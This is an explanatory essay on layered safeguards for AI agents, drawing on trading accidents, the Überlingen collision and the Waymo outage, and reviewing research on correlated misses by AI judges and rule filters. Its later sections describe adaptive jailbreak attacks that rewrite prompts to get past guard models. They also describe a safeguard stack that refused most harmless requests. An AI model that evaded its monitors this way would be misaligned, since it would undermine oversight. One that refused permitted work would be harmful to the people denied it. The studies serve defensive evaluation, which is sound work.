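The exchanges had much less information. They received valid orders from a large member and had no record of what Knight's customers had asked for. Prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks in which Knight made over half the trades, but a pause that requires a 10% move within five minutes won't trigger when a price takes 45 minutes to move that far.

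Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule. The trading loss was about 38 times as large, so Knight already had a strong incentive to prevent such an accident. It had also had a warning the October before the accident, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight had fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

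### Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the total value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two British regulators that fined Citigroup, the trader didn't notice because they checked only one of the fields showing the basket's value. That field showed the number of units multiplied by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on.

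| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival at the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Reached the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | – | $1.4 billion |

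Traders couldn't override the order-entry system's hard limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares for each stock. These limits were far too loose. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed even though the basket was more than 7,000 times too large. The London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013.

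The system also had soft limits, which a trader could override. It displayed 711 warnings in one window with only the first 18 visible, and the trader overrode all the soft ones without scrolling. A $100 million soft limit on the whole basket triggered, but because the price data was missing, its message showed only that the system couldn't find the total. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the other British regulator, adds that this message was at the bottom of the list. A final window then showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

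The next system rejected seven orders because data was missing or markets were closed for a holiday. This was luck, since neither reason was related to the orders' size. Its other controls suspended most of the remaining orders as they traded. One control, which was supposed to suspend an order if the stock's price moved too far, suspended only eight. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and hadn't reviewed it since.

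Citigroup's human monitors didn't stop the trade either. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders but didn't act on them. It was busy phoning colleagues to find out why the market was falling. Software filtered out most of the alerts that a second team should have received. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders.

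The exchanges couldn't have detected a $444 billion order, because the algorithm was dividing each sale into small pieces to spread over the day, and only those pieces reached the market. One index of European shares fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

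In an earlier accident, the exchange's limit did work. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required a purchase and an equal sale at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two and resubmitted one part, for 2 million shares, with no price limit. They didn't notice until after the closing auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

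Citigroup then changed its software to keep orders within each exchange's size limit. This prevents accidental rejections, but it also means the exchanges' limits on single orders no longer restrict how much Citigroup trades in total.

### Setting graduated limits

These accidents suggest setting tight limits near the agent and wide ones at the platform, each based on the information available at that layer. An exchange has to accept the largest order that any honest member might send, so its limits will be loose for almost everyone. A firm knows what each of its desks normally trades and can set its limits not far above that.

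The same approach would work in the glove market. Suppose a purchasing service runs agents for 50 clinics, and on a normal day 20 of them order $500 worth of gloves each.

| Layer | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software around each agent | $1,000 per order and $2,000 per week | The clinic's usual order and its budget |
| Purchasing service | $20,000 per day for all its agents | Twice its normal daily total |
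| Marketplace | $100,000 per order and $200,000 per day | The largest hospital's orders and the supplier's capacity |

If a faulty update makes all 50 agents order $1,000 of gloves at once, each order is within its clinic's limit, but the purchasing service stops them when the total reaches $20,000. The marketplace might have accepted the full $50,000, which is well within what it can safely handle. Its limits are for aggregate problems, such as total orders exceeding the supplier's capacity, and for cases where an operator's own limits fail.

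A firm can check whether a limit is tight enough by working out the largest mistake it would let through. Citigroup's $2 billion limit for each stock would have allowed a 349-stock basket worth $698 billion. After the accident, Citigroup cut that limit to $250 million and added a $4 billion hard limit for a whole basket. The new basket limit would have stopped the $444 billion mistake, but it is 69 times the $58 million the trader intended. It would allow the $580 million basket created by typing one extra zero.

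The last check should come after any software that could change or multiply an order. Knight's best checks came before the router, so they couldn't catch the router's mistakes. A running total should also include orders sent but not yet executed. Knight's position limits left these out, while RTS 6 requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it.

If someone loosens a limit in an emergency, the change should expire on a set date unless a second person renews it. Operators should also send absurdly large orders through the whole route in a test environment. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and had not followed trades from one system to the next.

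Tight limits sometimes block legitimate orders. The purchasing service would therefore need someone who can quickly approve an unusually large order, and that person shouldn't be the one who placed it.

We know much less about how often such limits succeed, because regulators write reports about the accidents that limits fail to prevent, and a limit that stops a typing error usually leaves no public record. The Citigroup case is partly an exception, since its controls stopped most of the basket. But these cases were accidents, and someone trying to get around the limits could have split up the orders.

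### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

A stock order contains little more than the name of a stock, whether to buy or sell, a quantity and a price. Software can check an order against numerical limits. AI agents also write messages, share files and agree to contracts, and the harm these cause often depends on their content. Operators can limit how many files an agent sends in an hour, but one file could contain every patient's records. Graduated limits are therefore useful mainly for money, quantities and the rate of actions, and other harms need different controls.

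Exchanges also have a constantly updated market price to compare each order with. A used-phone marketplace has no single correct price for a scratched phone, so a price collar there would have to be much wider. Halts are also hard to apply in other settings. Stopping share trading for 15 minutes is usually tolerable, but a signal controller can't freeze every car where it is, and a clinic that has run out of gloves may not be able to wait.

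The biggest difference from electronic trading is that AI agents have no licensed brokers. An exchange deals only with members it has vetted, and a broker that lets bad orders through can lose money, pay a fine or lose its access to the market. By contrast, anyone can run a shopping agent and send it to a store's ordinary web pages.

Payment companies may be the closest substitute. A card issuer already sets a credit limit, can refuse a payment and has a record of the customer's card spending across many stores. It could give each agent its own card with a lower limit that only the customer can raise. But the issuer usually learns only the store and the amount, so it couldn't check what the agent had bought.

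## Which layer prevails in a conflict or an outage

Layers of control in electronic trading rarely conflict, because each one either passes an order or blocks it, and a single block stops the order. The same rule suits most purchases by AI agents, but it fails when two layers require different actions or when doing nothing is dangerous. For those cases, platforms and operators have to decide in advance whose instruction takes priority and what each does if the other stops responding.

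### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying to Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. They collided near Überlingen, and all 71 people on the two planes died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the collision.

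Two layers could have kept the planes apart. One was an air traffic controller in Zurich, who was responsible for both. The other was TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), a device on each plane that works without help from the ground. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and works out their distance and direction. Every second it recalculates the time until the planes will be closest. At high altitude it announces "traffic, traffic" when about 48 seconds remain. If the planes are still in danger with about 35 seconds left, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two planes' devices coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, and the device's timing is based on them starting within five seconds.

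| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both devices announce "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev's device announces "climb" and the Boeing's "descend" |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | The Boeing's device announces "increase descent" |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear it |
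| 8 | The Tupolev's device announces "increase climb" |
| 0 | The planes collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the device was advising a climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew also descended, following the advisory from their own device.

Each instruction would probably have worked if both crews had followed the same source. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so the Boeing would have passed safely above it by staying at 36,000 feet. If the Tupolev had climbed, the Boeing would have passed below. TCAS can reverse its advisories when a crew does the opposite of what it advised, but only if the plane that was higher is now more than 100 feet below the other. This condition keeps TCAS from changing its instructions too often, but the two planes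 descended almost together and never met it.

The controller could not see the advisories. His radar refreshed every 12 seconds and first showed the Boeing's descent eight seconds before the collision. By then he was dealing with a third plane at another workstation. He was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had also disabled his visual conflict alert and his main phone lines.

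Controllers in Karlsruhe, who were responsible for neighbouring airspace, had received an alert about the two planes more than two minutes before the collision. They tried to phone Zurich eleven times. Their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before broadcasting a warning on the emergency frequency, and they couldn't reach him. BFU concluded that a broadcast would have added confusion and very probably wouldn't have prevented the collision. Still, the rules gave Karlsruhe no useful action to take when Zurich couldn't be reached.

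### How aviation settled the order of precedence

The written rules didn't clearly say which instruction the Tupolev's crew should follow. International procedures described TCAS indications as an aid to pilots and left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. Another international document, mostly about technical specifications, said pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions, along with looking out of the window, as the most important protection against collisions, but elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory.

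There are good reasons for the advisory to prevail. SKYbrary's *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* (2023) explains that the onboard device updates the planes' positions much more rapidly than even the best radar. The device has also coordinated with the other plane, so a crew that ignores an advisory may fly into the path the other crew has just taken to avoid a collision.

In October 2002, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow an advisory regardless of what the controller had said. *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a rule published by the British aviation regulator CAA, now requires this unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. SKYbrary's *ACAS* gives the same instruction from the revised international procedures.

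*ACAS Bulletin 22* says that pilots must obey the controller until TCAS issues an advisory, and then follow the advisory. It describes pilots who ignored the controller after hearing only a traffic warning, or after seeing another plane on their display. This is a mistake too, because the controller plans several minutes ahead for all the traffic in the area. The Tupolev's manual also gave the ground proximity warning priority over TCAS if both called for action.

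A clear rule doesn't guarantee compliance. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, assesses how pilots responded to advisories, using radar data from a study of nine million flight hours. It classifies only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots didn't follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still flew almost a third incorrectly. The full report (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) adds that some aircraft fly every day with the device out of service or set to give traffic warnings only.

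AI agents need similar switching points. In the glove market, an operator's cancellation could take precedence until the marketplace records the sale, after which the returns procedure applies. At a junction, a car's decision to brake for a pedestrian should override even a command the signal controller has just sent to move forward and clear a path for an ambulance, because the car has newer information.

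### The conflict monitor in a signal cabinet

The conflict monitor in an American signal cabinet can override the controller without examining its plan. The monitor measures the voltage on the wires that feed the lamps, so it can also detect a stuck switch or a short circuit. A technician configures it with a list of the pairs of traffic movements that can safely have green at the same time. If both movements in any other pair have a green or yellow light for about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller from the lamps and connects a simple flasher. Drivers then see flashing red in every direction, or flashing yellow on the main road and flashing red on the side road. The lights normally keep flashing until a technician resets the monitor. Many monitors also switch to flashing if the controller stops sending regular signals that it is working.

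A device this simple can guard a very complex AI because it doesn't have to predict or understand the AI's decisions. An engineer can test all 28 pairs of movements at a junction with eight movements (8 × 7 / 2), but nobody could test every combination of traffic, weather and sensor readings that the AI might receive. The supplier can also retrain the AI without anyone redesigning the monitor. For this to work, the monitor needs its own hardware, and the AI must not be able to change the list of permitted pairs.

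The method works only for a property that a simple device can check, and only if there is a safe state to switch to. The monitor can't detect whether the AI is letting a queue block the next junction. Flashing lights also let fewer cars through, so a fault that tripped 50 monitors at once would jam a district. A gateway could use the same design for spending limits, enforcing them with a small, separate program that the gateway's AI can't override.

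Flashing lights also need electricity, so without mains power or a backup battery, the signals go dark and each driver has to know what to do.

### Driverless cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car first requested confirmation from a remote employee that it was safe to go.

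Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that its cars wait for employees to answer their requests, and that employees usually answer promptly. Waiting is a sensible precaution for one car, and the cars had no notable trouble in the first hours of the outage. At about 5 pm, however, requests rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

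Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car needed outside help to proceed. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says the count includes stops with other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with cars. SFCTA also reported that Waymo's staff or first responders had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

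*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire, and a third obstructed the response at the burning substation. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because a suspension stops new trips but doesn't move cars that are already stuck.

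Waymo's emergency hotline also became overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. They had received a warning six months earlier. During an emergency on 8 June, they made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

The two accounts broadly agree on what happened, but each side had something to gain. Waymo was arguing against new rules, and the city wanted rules and access to Waymo's data. SFMTA admits that its records weren't designed to measure the effect of driverless cars and that this effect is hard to separate from the outage's. Waymo has not disclosed how long cars blocked traffic or how many remote employees it has per car.

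### A fallback that everyone uses at once

A fallback that works for one car can fail for a fleet. Suppose 800 cars share 40 remote employees, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together, the employees can answer 80 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request an hour, or about 13 requests a minute for the whole fleet.

Suppose that during a power cut each of the fleet's 800 cars sends a request after every six minutes of driving. At first the fleet sends 133 requests a minute, and a queue forms because only 80 a minute can be cleared. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the queue stops growing when 320 cars are waiting and the 480 still moving send 80 requests a minute. Each request then takes four minutes to clear, and 40% of the fleet is standing still at any moment.

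A modest change can have a large effect. In this invented example, if the cars asked half as often, they would send at most 67 requests a minute and no lasting queue would form. Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives cars the context to cross dark signals with fewer requests, and it has added an alert for sudden increases in requests. With fewer confirmations, Waymo relies more on each car's judgement, so it needs good evidence that this judgement is safe at dark junctions.

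Waymo says it introduced the confirmations during its early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. The fleet then grew, and nobody seems to have tested the fallback with a large fleet in a large outage. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent. Deciding which car should move first requires a view of the whole fleet.

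### Fail-open and fail-closed

When a check is unavailable, a fail-closed system blocks the action, and a fail-open system lets it through. A Waymo car that stopped to wait was failing closed. A stopped car can block an ambulance, so failing closed is not always the safer choice, though people often assume it is.

The choice depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the share of actions that the check would rightly have stopped, H the cost of letting one of these through, and D the cost of blocking a good action. For N actions, the expected costs are:

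Fail-open: N × p × H

Fail-closed: N × (1 − p) × D

Suppose a gateway's check is down for half an hour. Agents submit 2,000 orders in that time, and 1% of them are bad.

| | Glove orders that clinics can cancel | Payments that nobody can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of letting a bad one through | $20 | $2,000 |
| Cost of blocking a good one | $3 | $3 |
| Expected cost of failing open | $400 | $40,000 |
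| Expected cost of failing closed | $5,940 | $5,940 |

The gateway should therefore fail open for the glove orders and closed for the payments. The two options cost the same when p = D / (D + H), which is 13% for the glove orders and 0.15% for the payments.

During an outage, p may rise above 1%, because attackers who know that a gateway fails open have a reason to send bad orders then, or to cause the outage themselves. The gateway should therefore cap the total value of orders it accepts without a check. The harm from blocking can also grow with time. A clinic may hardly notice a delay of half an hour, but it could run out of gloves after a day. D should include harm to other people, such as the patient in a delayed ambulance, because otherwise a company will fail closed whenever the delay harms somebody else instead.

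Failing closed can also overload the gateway. If all 2,000 blocked agents retry every ten seconds, they send 12,000 requests a minute, compared with the usual 67. When the check comes back, this traffic could bring it down again. Operators should make their agents wait longer after each failed attempt, with some random variation so that they don't all return together. The gateway can also queue each order and tell the agent not to resend it.

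Most platforms will need different settings for different actions:

| Action | When the check is unavailable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching listings | Allow, with a limit on the rate | Little harm if the search is improper |
| Cancelling an order or withdrawing an agent's permissions | Allow, after confirming who is asking | These actions usually reduce the danger |
| Placing a small order that the buyer can cancel | Allow up to a total cap, and check later | A mistake is cheap to reverse |
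| Accepting orders against a supplier's capacity | Allow only from a small reserve set aside for outages | Without the running total, the marketplace could oversell |
| Sending patient records or an irreversible payment | Block and hold for a person | Nobody can undo a mistake |
| Crossing a dark junction | Treat it as a four-way stop | Waiting indefinitely blocks other traffic |

### Writing and drilling the rules

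A platform and its operators can use the following procedure. It extends the control diagram and contracts they have already drawn up.

1. **List the conflicts and silences.** For each action, note which layers can give incompatible instructions and what happens if each layer stops responding. Include the people who answer calls and approve actions.
2. **Name one winner for each conflict.** If refusing is safe, any layer can refuse. Otherwise, favour the layer with the newest relevant information and the ability to act in time. State what event gives it priority, when that priority ends and what exceptions apply.
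3. **Use the same wording everywhere.** The platform's terms, the operators' settings and the staff manuals should all give the same order of precedence. Someone should read them side by side, since the contradictions before Überlingen were spread across several documents.
4. **Inform the layer that loses.** The Boeing's crew needed 23 seconds to report its manoeuvre by radio. BFU recommended developing a way to send advisories to controllers automatically. In the same way, when an operator's software overrides a marketplace's instruction, it should immediately send the marketplace a message.
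5. **Set a fallback for each silence.** Specify how long to wait, what to do next and who can restore normal operation. If the fallback relies on a shared resource, such as a hotline, calculate the load when every agent uses it at once. Provide another fallback for when that resource is full.
6. **Drill the rules and repeat the drills as the system grows.** Send contradictory instructions in a test environment, switch off each check, and run the largest expected number of agents. Measure how many follow the rule and how quickly people respond.

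Practice may have made a difference at Überlingen. The Boeing's pilots had rehearsed advisories in a flight simulator and began to respond within about two seconds. The Tupolev's crew had completed theoretical training and some practice on a parked plane, but had never practised in a simulator. The comparison isn't a fair test because only the Tupolev's crew received a conflicting instruction, which a useful drill would include.

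For driverless cars, SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans suited to the size of each fleet. Companies would test the plans with city agencies, first in discussion exercises and then on the road if an agency asked, and update them as their fleets or service areas grew. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further. He argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

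A drill should also test whether one layer's warnings reach the other. San Francisco already sends companies notices to keep cars away from emergencies. During the December outage, the city sent two of these notices about a fire, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the city's fire and emergency departments recommended connecting the notices directly to Waymo's software. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representative said he couldn't commit to that but was willing to discuss it.

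## Measuring how much a second safeguard adds

Even if a platform and an operator agree on whose check prevails, they may not know whether two checks stop much more harm than one. If the platform's check misses only 10% of harmful orders, it should catch 90% of those the operator's check lets through, but only if the two checks don't tend to miss the same orders.

### The joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of harmful actions that every safeguard in a stack fails to stop. Suppose one safeguard misses a share p₁ of harmful actions and another misses p₂. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, then

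joint miss rate = p₁p₂

Two safeguards that each miss 10% would together miss 1%. The general formula is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both safeguards miss exactly the same actions. It is negative if each safeguard is more likely to catch an action when the other misses it. If each safeguard misses 10% and ρ is 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%. The second safeguard then catches 54% of what the first one misses, compared with 90% if the misses were independent.

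On any set of actions, the joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two separate miss rates, provided each check works as well alongside the other as it does alone. That may not be true of people who rely on each other's checks.

### Rules and AI judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards missed the same actions in a set of 1,119 labelled agent actions, such as commands to delete files or send out passwords. A correct system should block 560 of them. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that matched patterns in the text of each action. The other four were AI judges, language models that read an action and answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review".

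| Pair | Missed separately | Predicted joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and the Claude Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| The Claude Haiku and Claude Opus judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% (6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The correlation ρ is about zero between the rules and the Opus judge, and 0.43 between the two judges. The Opus judge missed 59 harmful actions. The rules caught 52 of these and the Haiku judge caught only 30, even though the Haiku judge was more accurate than the rules when tested alone. An independent safeguard that missed half of all harmful actions would have added about as much as the Haiku judge.

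Seven joint misses are too few to establish that the rules and the judge are independent, and Yang doesn't claim independence. The test actions also came from the project that developed the rules, and its team had used some of those actions to improve them. On a set of risky shell commands from another team, every safeguard missed most cases, and the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The judges still overlapped more with each other than with the rules.

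### Counting equivalent layers

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two safeguards is √(p₁p₂). The result is the number of independent layers, each missing a share g, that would give the same joint miss rate.

For the rules and the Opus judge, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119. This gives ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.06 layers (95% range 1.7 to 2.5). For the two judges, g is 0.105, which gives ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.32 layers (95% range 1.2 to 1.5).

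The score can be misleading if one safeguard is much better than the other. Suppose one misses 50% of harmful actions, the other misses 1%, and the weaker one catches nothing the stronger one misses. The weaker safeguard adds no protection, but the pair scores 1.74. Yang therefore reports the lowest score each pair could have, which is 1.06 for the rules and the Opus judge and 1.00 for the two judges.

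The score also doesn't measure how safe a stack is. Two independent safeguards that each miss half of all harmful actions score a perfect 2 but together miss a quarter of them. A company comparing stacks should look at the joint miss rate first, then use the equivalent-layers score to understand why that rate is high or low.

### What accuracy leaves out

A safeguard can become more accurate without making the stack any safer. Yang added rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's own misses by 20%. But the new rules added nothing to any stack of three judges, because every harmful action they caught had already been caught by at least one judge in each stack.

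Yang also compared adding the original rules with adding a fourth judge. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang counted the actions that the group missed and the added safeguard caught, treating requests for human review as misses. Across the four groups, the rules caught a total of 86 and the fourth judge caught 22.

Even when a second safeguard fails in different places from the first, its value depends on how many harmful actions it catches. The original rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a set of cloud and infrastructure actions they weren't written for. Even if those misses are independent of a judge's, the rules would let through about half of the harmful actions the judge misses.

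### When a judge asks for a person

A judge can answer "review" instead of allowing or blocking an action. The GPT-5.5 judge did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, more often than any other judge. If a review counts as a catch, the GPT-5.5 judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions, the lowest rate of the four judges. If a review counts as a miss, it missed 9.8%, slightly less than the Opus judge's 10.9%.

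Counting requests for review as catches changed five of Yang's conclusions, each time making the GPT-5.5 judge look better. For example, this judge appeared to catch 21 harmful actions that the other three judges missed, but eight of those catches were requests for review.

The right count depends on whether a person will respond before the action takes effect, and how often that person will reject a harmful action. If a gateway releases an order after an hour without a reply, for example, an unanswered review counts as a miss. Yang had no data on reviewers. The GPT-5.5 judge allowed eight harmful actions outright and sent 47 to reviewers. If reviewers rejected 80% of those 47, about 17 of the 560 would get through, or 3.1%.

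### Attackers who adapt

Yang's 1.3% joint miss rate is an estimate for actions like those in the test, and nobody adjusted those actions to get past the safeguards. An attacker who knows the rules may be able to write harmful commands that match none of them. The joint miss rate for those commands would then be the judge's own, which was 10.5% in Yang's data. It could be higher if the attacker also writes text to mislead the judge.

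Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use attackers that adapt. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it should refuse. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. For each of 100 harmful requests, a program rewrote the prompt over many rounds, keeping the versions that worked best against the safeguard in place.

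With no safeguards, 74% of these attacks succeeded. A guard model, a separate AI that classifies prompts and answers, reduced this to 3%. A safeguard that gave the model slightly altered copies of the prompt and compared its answers reduced it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference. When a different attacker used an AI to rewrite its own prompts, 19% of attacks got past the guard model, even though that attacker had a thirtieth of the search budget.

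Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that researchers can mean three different things when they say two safeguards fail together. An attacker may get the same request past both by using a different prompt for each. A single prompt may get past both. Or an attacker may find a way through the whole stack while it is running. The joint miss formula describes the second case, in which both safeguards check the same prompt, but a company using the stack faces the third.

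When the researchers attacked each safeguard separately, the results for pairs that didn't include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Part of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, with or without safeguards, rather than because the safeguards shared a weakness. Even two runs of the same attack against the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62. Differences in difficulty accounted for 71% of the correlation on Vicuna-7B, but only 34% on Llama-2, which refuses more readily.

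Two of the safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 on a shared set of 800 prompts. Neither blocked any of the prompts, so both passed on the model's own answers. A test should therefore include a run with no safeguards for comparison.

Testing the safeguards separately also made the stack look more effective than it was. Without the guard model, the separate tests suggested that 47.3% of attacks would get past all six remaining safeguards, but 57.3% got past the assembled stack. The best single safeguard let through 64.7%, so adding the other five lowered the rate by only 7.4 percentage points. In four pairs that the researchers assembled, adding the weaker safeguard brought no improvement.

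The full stack of seven was much better at blocking attacks, but it also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, while the model alone refused eight. Based on separate tests, the expected number for the stack was 60. Newer models and better safeguards would give different numbers, but Yang's results are still a better guide to accidents and careless attacks. A platform that expects determined attackers should test the assembled stack, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did.

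### Why separately built software fails together

Software engineers tested the assumption of independent failures long before AI judges existed. They hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, which involves having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions, and using the majority answer.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two universities each write a program for the same anti-missile problem. The students weren't allowed to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests.

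Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126. One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lay on a straight line. When they do, the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Students at different universities made the same kinds of mistakes, so communication between them was an unlikely cause.

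Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. This shared difficulty can cause a lot of overlap in what two judges miss. Suppose 21% of harmful actions are hard to recognise, and two judges each miss half of these at random but catch all the others. Each judge then misses 10.5% of all harmful actions, and both miss 21% × 50% × 50%, or about 5.2%. These are the figures Yang found for the Haiku and Opus judges, even though the judges in this example share no flaw.

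Yang estimated that 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap came from shared difficulty, depending on which other safeguards Yang used to measure difficulty and how Yang counted reviews. The joint miss rate is the same whatever the cause, but the remedy may differ. Clearer product descriptions can make hard cases easier for every judge, while a flaw in one model may require a different model.

A 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately developed programs tend to fail together. Littlewood and Miller extended it in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), showing that using different methods to develop each version makes joint failures less likely. In theory, the versions can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent, because cases that are hard for one method may be easy for another.

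For example, suppose half of all bad glove orders have the wrong quantity and half rely on a misleading product description. A rule misses 1% of the wrong quantities and 20% of the misleading descriptions, and an AI judge does the reverse. Each misses 10.5% overall, but together they miss only 0.2%, compared with 1.1% if their misses were independent.

AI coding agents repeat the pattern that Knight and Leveson found. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 problem to agents using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake: they checked the size of the circle passing through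 three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, and the two circles differ for some triangles.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program that failed 10,469 times accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting was much less effective against the mistake that many programs shared, and some groups of three still failed 419 times.

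### Same model, different company

Using the same model twice appears to be the weakest form of diversity. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement in reliability that it would have given if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting gave less than 30%.

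Yang paired the GPT-5.5 judge with a judge from another company, DeepSeek. The pair counted as 1.26 equivalent layers, no better than two judges from the same company. The DeepSeek judge paired with the rules counted as 1.83. Both figures count reviews as misses.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains why using models from different companies is weak evidence that two checks are independent. The models may have been trained on much of the same public text or descend from the same base model, and the companies may use similar safety training, tools and instructions. The paper also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. If that trend continues, using better models for both checks could reduce the number of problems each one misses but increase the share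 of those misses that they have in common.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines safeguards with similar training. Alignment techniques are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together.

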